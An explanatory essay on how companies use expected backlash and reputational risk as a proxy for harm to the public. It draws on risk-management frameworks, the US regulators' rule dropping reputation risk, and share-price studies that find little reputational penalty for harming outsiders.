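# Reputational risk as a corporate proxy for harm to the public

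## Reputational risk and how harm to the public enters it

Reputational risk is the chance that a company loses money or freedom to act because others come to think worse of it. Customers may leave, good staff may go elsewhere, lenders may want higher interest, and a regulator may start to read closely the applications it used to approve with little review. Large companies commonly list reputational risk alongside fire, fraud, cyberattacks and bad debts as a risk to the business.

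How a company assesses reputational risk also matters to the public, because companies rarely measure public harm directly. They instead estimate the bad press, lost customers, new regulation and lawsuits that a harm may bring them, and classify much of this as reputational risk. Such damaging reactions, whether from media, customers, staff, investors, courts or regulators, are called backlash. Managers use expected backlash as a proxy for the harm itself. This proxy is often useful, but it can miss serious harms that provoke little backlash, just as a temperature check detects many infections but misses those that cause no fever.

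### Whose objectives, and whose opinion

Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process for listing, scoring and treating whatever could stop the company meeting its objectives. One widely used framework is from COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission), a private US body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes the practice as "the culture, capabilities, and practices that organizations integrate with strategy-setting" and apply when carrying out the strategy, to manage risk while creating and preserving value. eCampusOntario's *3.3 COSO Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Framework* gives COSO's definition of risk as the possibility that an event will affect whether the organisation achieves its strategy and business objectives. ISO 31000, an international standard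 for risk management, ties risk to objectives in much the same way.

These objectives are the organisation's own, which is reasonable enough because a framework for running a firm has to start from what the firm is trying to do. But this determines how harm to the public can count. A company that has made public safety one of its objectives can list an injury to a member of the public as a failure in itself, and COSO does ask boards to check a strategy against the organisation's mission and core values. For any other company, the injury counts only if it harms the company through a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or a damaged reputation.

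Definitions of reputational risk are also concerned with harm to the company. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, gave a standard definition for banks in *Enhancements to the Basel II framework* (2009), issued after the financial crisis. It defines reputational risk as the risk that arises when certain people think badly of a bank in a way that can damage its ability to keep or win business and to continue borrowing. These people are customers, counterparties (those on the other side of the bank's trades), shareholders, other investors, holders of the bank's debt, market analysts, regulators and "other relevant parties". Nearly everyone on that list deals with the bank, advises those who do, or supervises it. A family that has been hurt by the bank's lending but has no account there is included only if somebody judges it to be a relevant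 party.

The US Federal Reserve's examination manual defined reputational risk more bluntly, as the potential for negative publicity about a bank's practices, "whether true or not", to drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to expensive litigation, according to WBK's *Federal Reserve Seeks to Codify the Removal of “Reputational Risk”*, a law firm's note. This definition includes false stories that drive customers away but excludes true ones that nobody prints.

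Economists call a company the first party to its own dealings. Second parties are those who deal with it, such as customers, investors and suppliers. Third parties are affected by the company but have no dealings with it, such as a household downwind of its plant or a pedestrian hit by a car it sold to someone else. (Bank regulators and procurement departments often use "third party" for a contractor or client, whom economists would call a second party.) An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on others and that the company does not pay. Second parties can suffer externalities too, if they buy something without knowing what it will do to them, but unlike third parties they can put pressure on the company by taking their business, money or labour elsewhere.

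Backlash can reduce an externality. A company that expects backlash over a harm to hurt its business has a motive to prevent the harm, much as if the state had taxed it. But a legislature that taxes pollution can at least try to match the tax to the damage. The size of the penalty from backlash depends on readers, customers, jurors and investors, who each act for their own reasons, and none of them is responsible for making the total match the damage.

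*A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks from institutional risks. Societal risks are risks to society, such as contaminated food or an unsafe railway. Institutional risks are risks to the organisation that manages the societal ones, such as blame, lawsuits, budget cuts or a loss of public confidence. The paper is about regulation, and it argues that the two kinds of risk reinforce each other. The more openly a body sets out to control a danger, the more visible its inevitable failures become, and the more it then has to manage the danger to itself. The distinction applies to companies with little change. A chemical leak is a societal risk, and the headline about the leak is an institutional one. Reputational risk is entirely institutional, which is why critics such as the accounting scholar Michael Power have worried about organisations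 that come to manage little else.

### From a harm to a cost

If solvent from a factory seeped into the groundwater under a town, how well a headline would serve as a proxy for the leak would depend on the chain of events connecting the two.

The harm occurs: people drink the water and over some years a number of them fall ill. So far the company has lost nothing.

Somebody then has to notice the harm. A doctor may see more cases of one disease than expected, or a routine test may find solvent in a well. If the disease is common, a few dozen extra cases can go unnoticed, and the families will blame age or bad luck.

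Attribution means tracing a harm to the company that caused it, well enough to blame or sue that company. People can notice the illness without being able to attribute it. If three factories near the town use the same solvent, a patient may be quite sure that the solvent made her ill but not know which company to blame.

Even if the harm is traced to one factory, it creates a reputational risk only if it angers people who can hurt the company. If the factory sells industrial coatings to carmakers, angry residents of the town can't boycott it, because they never bought from it. They need to persuade someone with power over the company, such as a newspaper that the carmakers' customers read, a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages, a planning authority, or a pension fund that owns shares in the company.

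Those people must then act in a way that takes money from the company. Some loud anger costs it little. A three-week boycott may only delay purchases until the next month, while one carmaker's quiet decision to change suppliers could close the plant.

Last, the company discounts the loss to its present value. Managers give less weight to a dollar lost in fifteen years than to a dollar lost this year, because money they keep now can earn a return in the meantime. At 10% a year, a rate within the range companies use to judge investments, a dollar lost in fifteen years counts as about 24 cents today.

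These steps can be written as a product:

**B = n × t × r × L × d**

B is the expected cost of backlash. The chance that people notice the harm is n, the chance that they then trace it to the company is t, and the chance that people able to impose a cost react once they know whom to blame is r. L is the company's loss if they do react, and d is the discount factor, which turns a future loss into its value today. The formula assumes that the harm happens. For a harm that may never happen, B has to be multiplied by the probability that it does. The formula also treats everyone who might react as one group. A fuller version would add up separate terms for customers, courts and regulators, but its structure would be the same.

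Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them lowers the product. If nobody can trace the harm, t is zero and so is the product, no matter how angry people would have been or how much they could have cost the company.

### Two harms of the same size

Two harms that cost the public the same amount can pose very different reputational risks to a company. In an invented example, two harms each cost the public 100 million dollars, and a backlash over either would cost the company 200 million dollars in lost sales, damages and other losses. One is a visible harm to customers, such as an appliance that catches fire in their kitchens. The other is a slow, diffuse harm, spread over so many people that each bears little of it or cannot notice it, such as a small rise in a common illness across a region.

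| Invented figures | Visible harm to customers | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the public | $100 million | $100 million |
| n, chance of notice | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| t, chance of tracing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| r, chance of a costly reaction | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L, company's loss if it comes | $200 million | $200 million |
| Years until the loss | 1 | 15 |
| d, at 10% a year | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| **B, expected cost of backlash** | **about $118 million** | **about $0.9 million** |

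The fires score about 137 times as high as the illness. Most of that gap comes from the three chances, whose product is 36 times as large for the fires. Discounting accounts for the remaining factor of nearly four. A company that valued the future as highly as the present would still score the fires at about 130 million dollars and the illness at under 4 million.

A rational company would spend up to 118 million dollars to prevent the fires, which is more than the damage they would do, because the backlash would exceed the harm. It would spend less than a million to prevent the illness. If a filter costing 5 million dollars would prevent the illness altogether, the public would gain 100 million and the company would lose about 4 million by installing it. Someone may object that the illness also lies years ahead, so its cost to the public should be discounted too. But even if all of the illness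 were fifteen years away and discounted at the same steep rate, the damage would be worth about 24 million dollars today. That is still far more than the filter costs, though the company would still lose money by installing it.

The size of the public harm enters the formula only through L, with no separate term for how many people fell ill or how ill they were. If a worse harm brings bigger damages and angrier customers, L rises and so does the proxy. A bigger harm may also be easier to notice, but only if it grows in a way that people can see. However, L can be only weakly related to the harm. For the illness to score as high as the fires with its chances unchanged, the company would have to stand to lose about 27 billion dollars, over a hundred times what the public lost.

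Scores like these affect which risks get resources. COSO remarks that one could consider every risk "a request for resources", and a request backed by 118 million dollars of expected loss will win out over one backed by 0.9 million. The process also discourages spending too much on a risk. In its 2012 guidance on risk assessment, COSO gives the purpose of scoring as keeping risks within set tolerances "without being overcontrolled or forgoing desirable opportunities". By that standard, the manager who buys the 5-million-dollar filter has overcontrolled a small risk, so a company can decide against the filter without anyone being callous.

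### Scales that measure publicity

Few companies write out a formula like this one. The usual tool is a matrix, in which an assessor scores each risk's impact, often from 1 to 5, and its likelihood on a similar scale, then multiplies the two scores. To keep assessors consistent, the matrix has a row of short descriptions for each kind of impact, normally including reputation.

British health services are public bodies, not companies, but they publish their risk matrices. ELFT's *Appendix 6 Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), from the East London NHS Foundation Trust, has the same wording in its row for "Adverse publicity/reputation" as the matrix of BSO (2026), the Business Services Organisation of Northern Ireland's health service. The lowest grade covers rumours and a potential for public concern. The next is local media coverage with a short-term reduction in public confidence, followed by local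 coverage with a long-term reduction. National media coverage ranks above both.

This row measures how far the news travels and how long people's confidence stays down. The assessor assumes that the public has already noticed the event and connected it with the organisation, and grades the reaction. The number of people hurt does not affect the score. A chief executive's tasteless remark that injures no one but reaches the national papers can therefore score higher for impact than a slow fault that shortens a few hundred lives but that no journalist can turn into a story. The fault would stay at the level of rumours, so even if it were nearly certain to occur, it would score 1 for impact times 5 for likelihood, or 5 out of a possible 25.

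The health services also measure harm directly. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from a mental health and community trust in the north of England, has a separate row for the safety of patients, staff or public. Its lowest level covers injuries that need minimal or no treatment, and a higher level covers those that keep someone off work for more than three days. Because the safety row covers harm, the reputation row only has to cover reputation. However, the instructions tell the assessor to choose the most appropriate row for the risk, so somebody who sees a hazard mainly as a public relations problem could still grade it in the reputation row. A company whose matrix has rows for money, legal compliance and reputation, but none for the safety of people outside it, has only reputation as a proxy for harm to them.

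### The case for watching backlash

The proxy still has considerable advantages, most obviously that it costs less than measuring harm to the public directly. A company can estimate backlash from its sales figures, complaints, legal bills and press coverage, whereas measuring the harm itself would require epidemiologists or ecologists, years of data, and a view on what a lost year of life is worth. The estimate is also in dollars, so managers can compare it directly with the cost of a precaution. And the method works even on managers who have no interest in the public, which is an advantage over any scheme that relies on conscience.

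Backlash also moves faster than law. A liability suit can take years, and a new statute often takes longer. Customers can leave the day bad news breaks, and studies of share prices have found that investors can mark a company down within days.

Reputational risk also covers lawful harms. This may be its most valuable property, because laws tend to be passed only after people have been harmed. Before 2007, for example, many banks had set up legally separate investment vehicles, so that investors would bear the loss if a vehicle failed. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, when these vehicles got into difficulty during the financial crisis, some banks felt compelled to support them to preserve their own reputation. They covered investors' losses although neither the law nor any contract required it.

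The proxy worked here as its defenders hope, but the example has limits. The investors were second parties, and the banks needed their goodwill to keep raising money. The Basel Committee also presents the case as a warning. The banks took on extra credit and liquidity risk and strained their own capital when they rescued the vehicles, and many had not foreseen that their reputation was at stake. The committee advised measuring the effect of reputational risk "as precisely as possible", by translating it into credit, liquidity, market or operational losses and including it in stress tests.

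### The objection that nobody can measure it

US bank regulators have since concluded that such measurement does not work, at least when supervisors do it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted reputational risk as one of nine categories of risk in 1995, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, added it to its manuals in the 1990s. Both stopped examining banks for it in early 2025, and the Federal Reserve announced that June that it would do the same.

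In April 2026 the two agencies then issued a binding final rule, which took effect on 9 June. It forbids them to criticise a bank or take adverse action against it on the basis of reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed its own rule in February. On 2 June the regulators jointly removed the term from several shared documents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026).

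FDIC (2026) and the OCC give several reasons in the full text of the rule. Supervisors could not predict how the public would react to a bank's decisions, or accurately connect public opinion to the bank's condition. Damage to a bank's reputation mostly harms the bank through credit, market or operational losses, which examiners already watch. Supervising reputation risk took time away from risks that examiners can quantify. Banks that dropped profitable customers to satisfy an examiner may even have ended up weaker. A footnote adds that banks had also been unable to explain how to measure reputation risk in their own risk programmes.

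The agencies also openly gave a political reason. An executive order of August 2025 had condemned "debanking", the closing of accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. The agencies feared that examiners could use reputation risk as a pretext for encouraging it.

The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help forecast bank failures once it accounted for CAMELS, the standard examination score for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Formal supervisory warnings that mentioned reputation did not predict failures either. These findings are evidence against the ratings, but only as predictors of bank failure, which is a rare and extreme outcome. A scandal can cost a bank billions without closing it. The management component of CAMELS may also have already reflected much of what examiners knew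 about a bank's conduct. The OCC did not test whether the ratings tracked harm to the public, which was never their purpose.

The rule defines reputation risk as only bad opinion whose causes have no clear and direct link to the bank's finances or operations. Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors lost confidence and withdrew their money. The agencies answered that those depositors feared for the banks' finances, and that such fears fall outside the definition. That may be right, but once the definition leaves out the kind of bad opinion that causes runs, it is less surprising that what remains has never brought down a bank.

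The charge of subjectivity is stronger. It applies mainly to r, the chance that people react, because r is a forecast of public opinion. One commenter told the agencies that reputation risk could be measured accurately, and the agencies replied that the commenter had offered no method they could use. In the invented example, if two honest assessors put r at 0.4 and 1 for the kitchen fires, they get about 59 and 147 million dollars, a range wide enough to justify almost any budget. If they put r at 0.1 and 0.6 for the diffuse illness, they get 0.3 and 1.7 million. A better method of measuring r would make these figures more reliable, but the illness would still come out far below the fires at any plausible value.

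Both sides were in effect arguing about the same property of the proxy, its reach into lawful conduct. Some commenters wanted to keep reputation risk because it let supervisors step in early, while a discriminatory or predatory practice was still taking shape. The agencies answered that discrimination and predatory lending remain illegal and that examiners will keep enforcing those laws. That answer does not cover practices that hurt people but that no law yet forbids, which is where backlash was supposed to have its advantage. But the businesses that had lost their accounts were lawful too, and many of them would deny that they had harmed anyone. Backlash follows disapproval, and people disapprove of many things besides harm. One commenter warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor gets a bank to drop a business by calling it a reputation risk, so that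 those who already have economic power gain more of it. The same imbalance exists in r, which counts only the reactions of people able to impose a cost.

The rule applies only to the regulators. Some commenters asked the agencies to stop banks from closing accounts over reputation on their own initiative, but the FDIC and the OCC declined, saying that the conduct of private firms was outside the rule's scope. American banks may therefore still consider how the public will see them, using any method they choose.

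## What share prices show about harm to customers and harm to outsiders

American bank regulators gave up on reputational risk partly because they could not forecast how the public would react. Measuring the damage after a scandal is easier. When news of misconduct comes out, investors who expect the company to pay fines or lose customers will pay less for its shares, and the fall in the share price is a rough estimate of what the backlash will cost the company. Economists have collected such estimates for hundreds of cases since the early 1980s. Most of these economists have found that companies' reputations suffer greatly when they harm people who trade with them, and little or not at all when they harm anyone else.

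### From a share price to a lost reputation

The method is called an event study. It measures how far a share price moves, beyond the market's own movement, when news comes out. The researcher first works out how the share normally behaves. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used 260 days of returns before each announcement to fit a straight line:

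**Expected return = α + β × market return**

Here β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, usually starting the day before the announcement in case the news leaked.

Part of any fall simply reflects the bill that the company will have to pay. To isolate reputation, researchers subtract the bill:

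**Reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − damages − clean-up costs**

Suppose a company is worth 10 billion dollars, with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. In the three days around a scandal, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4.2%. The market accounts for 1.2 points of that, so the abnormal fall is 3%, or 300 million dollars. If the company then pays a fine of 40 million, damages of 60 million and clean-up costs of 50 million, the other 150 million is its reputational loss, which is what investors expect it to lose because customers, staff, suppliers and lenders will deal with it on worse terms. If the clean-up had cost 200 million instead, the reputational loss would be zero, regardless of how bad the publicity was.

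Reputational loss is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it includes any error in the other figures. If the researcher leaves out lawyers' fees, or the profits that the company gives up when it stops the misconduct, these will be counted as lost reputation. If investors had partly expected the news, the price will fall too little and the estimate of reputational loss will be too small. The researcher also subtracts the penalty that the company eventually paid, which investors could only guess at on the day of the news. In the United States, years can pass between the first rumour of an investigation and the last settlement.

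British practice used to avoid much of this trouble. Until about 2011 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, normally published nothing about a case until it had finished the case. It then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation in a single statement, and private lawsuits hardly ever followed. The London Stock Exchange handled its own cases in the same way. Armour and colleagues started with all 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They were left with 40 after dropping cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news had come out at the same time.

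### Who can withdraw their trade

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), by the financial economist Jonathan Karpoff with Lott and Rankine, offers an explanation for why it should matter who the victims are. It uses the hypothetical example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream who, like the townspeople near the solvent factory, are not customers and so can't withhold their business. The company's customers could, but they have no direct reason to pay less for the plating, because the dumping has not made it any worse.

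When a company cheats its customers, they have reason to think it will cheat them again, so they buy elsewhere or ask for a discount. Employees it has cheated can likewise insist on higher wages, and suppliers can refuse to give credit. Economists expect this kind of punishment to be reliable because people only have to look after themselves, without feeling indignation on behalf of others.

If the explanation is right, harm to third parties should cost a company about as much as the law makes it pay. The explanation could be wrong in several ways, some of which Karpoff and colleagues list. A customer who learns that a company falsified its pollution records may wonder whether it also falsified other records, such as product tests. A waste-incineration firm with a bad record may have to spend more to get permission for its next site. Some customers and employees also care about pollution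 in rivers they never use, and may act on that concern. Whether their actions cost companies a noticeable amount is an empirical question.

### When the victims are customers or investors

Accounting fraud is the clearest case of harm to people who trade with the company, since it misleads the investors who supply its capital. False accounts inflate the share price, so some of the fall when the truth comes out is only a correction. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) subtracted both this correction and the legal penalties, and still attributed 66.6% of the loss in value to reputation, over 7.5 times the legal penalties. In an earlier study of frauds against private parties, Karpoff and Lott attributed over 90% of the total penalty to reputation.

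Researchers have also looked for the lost trade directly. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a digest of one such study, reports that firms caught in fraud earned less revenue and had to spend more on selling. When the share of a firm's sales going to a particular customer fell by 1%, the median loss was $1.23 million of net income. The total loss of wealth was far larger than the fines. In *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, Alexander (1999) examined public companies accused of federal crimes and found that the accusations often came with reports of customers ending or suspending business, and of turnover among managers or employees. These findings are useful because they do not depend on the subtraction. They show people changing their terms of trade, as the explanation requires.

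In the British sample, 26 of the 40 cases involved harm to customers or investors. Several insurers had sold mortgage endowment policies to people who should not have bought them, and some companies had been late in giving the market bad news. In these 26 cases, shares fell by an average of 2.62% relative to the market. Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of market value, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31%.

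Armour and colleagues are best known for finding that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of fines. That ratio covers all 40 cases, including those that harmed outsiders, and leaves out compensation to victims. The average reputational loss was 1.41% of market value, while companies paid an average of 0.15% in fines and 0.12% in compensation. The reputational loss was about five times what they paid in total. For the 26 cases alone, it was between seven and eight times.

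Lost profits could explain the gap, since a bank that has to stop mis-selling a product also loses the income from it. Armour and colleagues tested this by separating misconduct that had clearly raised profits from misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential data. Reputational losses did not differ significantly between the two groups, so lost profits are unlikely to be the main cause.

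### When the victims are outsiders

In the other 14 British cases, the victims had no dealings with the company. Shares in these companies rose by an average of 0.24%, although the fines were slightly larger relative to the companies' value than those for harming customers. After the subtraction, their average reputational gain was 0.43%, which could easily be due to chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

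The largest body of evidence on harm to outsiders is about pollution. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. They concluded that companies that break environmental laws lose a significant amount of market value, but that the loss is similar in size to their legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, shares fell by 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58% when it first reported formal charges.

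Penalties accounted for most of what investors lost. They averaged 2.26% of market value in the cases for which Karpoff and colleagues could find them, while the average share-price fall was only 0.62%. The gap is more likely to exist because many cases first reached the newspapers at settlement, when investors already knew about them and the price had already fallen, than because polluting improved the companies' reputations. With those cases left out, damage to reputation made up about 20.5% of the loss, which was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. If shares fell by about 1.6% in the remaining cases, the reputational loss was roughly a third of 1% of a company's value.

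Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, tested the trading explanation directly by looking for events that would anger people without affecting the quality of the company's products or breaking any understanding with its staff and suppliers. They found 73 such events in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1970 and 1992, all involving electric power or oil companies. The overall share-price response was insignificant. This result also makes the findings on fraud more credible, because a flaw in event studies that produced large reputational losses there should have produced them here too.

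*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis of the 1980–2000 cases, confirmed its findings, and applied the same design to more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant. Legal penalties, the part of the cost that does not depend on reputation, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market values.

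These studies mostly concern L in the formula for expected backlash, the company's loss if people react. They cover only harms that somebody had already noticed and traced to a company. For harm to outsiders, L seems to consist largely of what courts and regulators make the company pay, which is why Karpoff and colleagues in 1999 favoured heavier legal penalties for pollution than for fraud. This pattern also weakens one of the main arguments for the proxy, that reputational risk covers harms that are still lawful. If injuring outsiders costs a company only the legal penalty, injuring them lawfully may cost it nothing.

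The size of the reputational loss also does not seem to follow the size of the harm. The FSA was supposed to set its fines according to the seriousness of the misconduct, yet Armour and colleagues found no significant relation between what a company paid and how much reputation it lost. In the pollution cases, falls in share prices followed the size of the eventual fine or damage award but not the clean-up cost, which is probably the better guide to the damage. In 1999 Karpoff and colleagues found that the type of pollution, the size of the company and whether the charge was criminal explained very little of the variation in fines.

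### How much the small samples can rule out

Fourteen companies are too few to establish that the average loss is zero. The published averages and t-statistics (each average divided by its standard error) imply a 95% confidence interval for each group, which is roughly the range of true averages compatible with the data.

| Cases | Number | Average reputational effect, % of market value | 95% confidence interval |
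|---|---|---|---|
| UK, customers or investors harmed | 26 | 2.3% loss | 4.8% loss to 0.1% gain |
| UK, third parties harmed | 14 | 0.4% gain | 1.8% loss to 2.7% gain |
| US pollution, 1980–1991, penalty known | 35 | 0.15% gain | 1.8% loss to 2.1% gain |

The last row comes from the 1999 paper by Karpoff and colleagues. The paper covers 283 violations, but only 35 in which the first report was an allegation or a charge and the actual penalty was known. In those 35 cases, the company's shares fell 1.55% on average, and the penalty averaged 1.70% of its market value.

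Harming either group of outsiders could therefore have cost the companies as much as 1.8% of their value in lost reputation without the studies detecting it. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $180 million, which would pay for a good deal of prevention. The data are consistent with no reputational loss, but also with one more than half as large as the loss from harming customers.

The well-known customer result is somewhat uncertain, because its confidence interval just reaches zero. Other tests support it better. A rank test, which limits the influence of a few extreme cases, shows a clear share-price loss for firms that harmed customers or investors and none for firms that harmed third parties. Armour and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found a gap of 2.8 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand if the groups did not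 differ. Allowing for company size, the penalty, the industry and the financial crisis reduced the gap to 1.5 points, which was still statistically significant. When they put back most of the cases they had dropped, bringing the sample to 80, the share-price fall for harm to customers and investors halved to 1.32%, and the 23 third-party cases showed a tiny rise. The evidence that the groups differ is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

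It is also hard to say how badly anyone was hurt in the 14 British cases involving outsiders. Seven were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator, four were weak checks against money laundering, and most of the rest concerned improper trading or poor controls. Investors may have ignored these cases because the harm was slight, whoever bore it. Karpoff and colleagues admitted in 1999 that the same could be true of pollution. If the violations did little damage on average, a negligible reputational penalty would be about right, and the legal penalties would be too high.

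That reading is harder to accept for the worst of their cases, such as the storage tank that ruptured in 1986 and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. But averages are weak evidence about the worst cases. A proper test would also need to compare harms of equal severity to customers and to outsiders, and none of these studies does that.

### Losses that take longer than three days

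A critic might say that event studies cover the wrong period. Customers leave gradually over months, and a good engineer who is ashamed of her employer may wait for her next job offer before she quits, so a three-day window seems bound to miss both.

Economists reasonably argue that a loss that builds up slowly should still lower a company's share price at once if investors see it coming, because the price reflects what they expect the company to earn over many years. Some evidence suggests that they do see it coming. In the British cases, the fall in share prices for harming customers did not reverse over the next ten days. Karpoff and colleagues in 1999 found later articles about 64 of their pollution cases, and these articles had no significant effect on prices. If investors had badly underestimated the damage at first, the later news should have pushed prices down further.

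After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP's shares lost about half their value by the end of June. A news release carried by The Hill describes a study that compared BP with a statistical estimate of how it would have fared without the accident. BP's measured reputation dropped by 50% and was still impaired in 2017, but its longer-term share returns did not fall significantly below the estimate, either one to two years after the accident or two to seven. Perhaps the initial fall in the share price already reflected the full cost of the bad reputation, or perhaps a bad reputation costs an oil company little, since few motorists choose a petrol station by its owner's safety record. Either way, investors did not later discover a large loss that they had missed in 2010.

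Other results suggest that slow losses can be substantial. Global Trading's *Stronger ESG risk mitigation practices generate better returns* reports on a study of 13,000 environmental, social and governance (ESG) controversies at more than 3,000 public companies between 2013 and 2019. Moderate to severe controversies were followed by an average excess return of −4% over the next year, or a loss of about 400 million dollars for a typical company in the study, and more severe events had larger effects. That loss is much larger than any of the three-day figures for harm to outsiders. But it includes fines and other direct costs, and it combines harm to outsiders with harm to customers and governance failures such as fraud, so it doesn't show how much companies lose for harming outsiders.

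Small studies could not have found a loss of this kind even if it existed. If a share moves by 1.5% on a typical day for reasons unrelated to the market, these movements add up to about 2.6% over three days and 24% over a year of 250 trading days. Averaged over 14 companies, the sampling error for the year is still above 6%, so a true loss of 4% could not be distinguished from chance. A study would need about 140 companies for a loss of that size to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Researchers therefore have good reason to use short windows, but the evidence on outsiders then depends heavily on investors having guessed correctly in the first few days.

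### Whether outsiders now count for more

Most of the pollution in these studies happened before social media, and before large investment funds began to screen companies for their environmental records. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that attitudes have changed. It covers 156 reports of environmentally harmful behaviour by US companies, published in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1980 and 2009. Shares fell by an average of 0.65% over two days. The fall grew from a statistically insignificant 0.42% in the 1980s to 0.66% in the 1990s and 1.12% in the 2000s. The trend remained when Flammer allowed for the size and profitability of the companies, their industries and the type of event. Removing the 36 events involving Exxon, whose 1989 oil spill in Alaska had produced many of the reports, barely changed the average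 fall.

Flammer did not subtract fines, damages or clean-up costs, so the growing falls in share prices could reflect stricter law as well as angrier customers. Flammer reports that the number of federal environmental laws and amendments rose from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the early 2000s. Brady, Evans and Wehrly compared losses with penalties and found the opposite trend in share prices, and still no significant reputational loss. The two studies selected different events and ended in different years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

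Brady (2018) argues in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the undergraduate thesis behind the replication, that investors had started to pay more attention to companies' environmental records, so each new violation surprised them less. If so, the reputational penalty may exist but arrive gradually, before and after the announcement, where an event study would not detect it. This is plausible, but share prices would also fall less if fines had become less important to large companies. The fall in penalties relative to market value fits that simpler explanation.

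Studies of ESG news in general do not suggest that investors have become more altruistic. Summarizing one study, Mirova reports that environmental news moved share prices mainly when it was bad, and concludes that investors respond to news that changes a company's financial outlook, "not due to moral considerations". Customers could still react on moral grounds, and investors would then treat that reaction as a financial matter.

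*The Cost of Broken Promises*, a paper by Astvansh and Ramani forthcoming in the *Journal of Retailing*, looked for such a reaction directly by comparing companies' environmental footprints (the damage their operations do to nature) with their brand equity (the extra value customers place on a product because of its brand name). Companies with larger footprints had lower brand equity, which was linked to higher credit risk. Most of a footprint is legal, so this is evidence that backlash can extend to lawful harm, and that customers may penalise a company for damage they do not suffer themselves. The data are observational, so they cannot prove that larger footprints caused the lower brand equity.

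When Astvansh and Ramani split the footprint into its parts, however, they found that the companies' use of natural resources accounted for the link and their pollution did not. Pollution is the part most likely to make a neighbour ill, so customers' disapproval did not follow the harm to outsiders very closely. The disapproval was also stronger towards companies that advertised heavily or had a reputation for social responsibility, perhaps because customers felt these companies had broken a promise. Astvansh and Ramani advise managers to protect the brand by limiting their advertising, which might well reduce the backlash but would leave the company's footprint unchanged.

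## Harms that are spread thin, slow to appear or hard to trace

The share-price studies could include only harms that somebody had already noticed and blamed on a particular company. Many harms are never noticed or never blamed on one company. People may not notice a harm that is spread thinly. If several causes or several companies could have produced a harm, people may know about it but be unable to say who is responsible. If a harm takes decades to appear, the company will have discounted away most of its cost when it made the decision, and the managers who made that decision will usually have left.

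### A rise too small to see

Suppose 1% of people get a certain illness each year, and pollution from a factory raises that to 1.05%. A town of 70,000 would then have 735 cases a year instead of 700. Neither the patients nor their doctors could tell which 35 cases were the extra ones, because the illness looks the same whatever caused it. The yearly total typically varies by about 26 through chance alone, so 735 cases would not look unusual.

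An epidemiologist could still find the rise by comparing enough people. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each of two groups, one exposed to the pollution and one not:

**People per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference in rates)²**

Here p is the average of the two rates, and the factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 1% to 1.05%, the rule gives about 650,000 people per group. Researchers would have to follow the town and an unexposed town of the same size for more than nine years, by which time the factory would have caused about 325 extra cases.

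Because the difference in rates is squared, a harm becomes harder to detect as it spreads over more people, even if the total stays the same. In each row below, a company causes 1,000 extra cases a year.

| People exposed (invented figures) | Yearly rate of illness | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% rises to 1.5% | about 7,900 |
| 2 million | 1% rises to 1.05% | about 650,000 |
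| 20 million | 1% rises to 1.005% | about 64 million |

In the last row, a one-year study would need over three times as many exposed people as exist. Even these numbers hold only if the two groups are otherwise identical. One town may have older residents or more smokers than the other, which can easily change the rate of an illness by more than 5%, and a larger sample does not remove that error.

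Small financial losses go unnoticed for a different reason. A company that overcharges 50 million customers by two dollars each takes 100 million dollars. Any customer could find the overcharge by checking the bill, but two dollars is not worth an hour of their time.

### Proving who caused it

Suppose researchers establish that a company's pollution caused 50 of 1,050 cases of an illness. A patient who sues in an American court must usually show that the company more likely than not caused her own illness, but the chance that it did is just under 5%. Every other patient has the same odds, so all 1,050 could lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 50 illnesses it caused. On statistics alone, the pollution would have to more than double the rate of the illness to be the probable cause of any one case.

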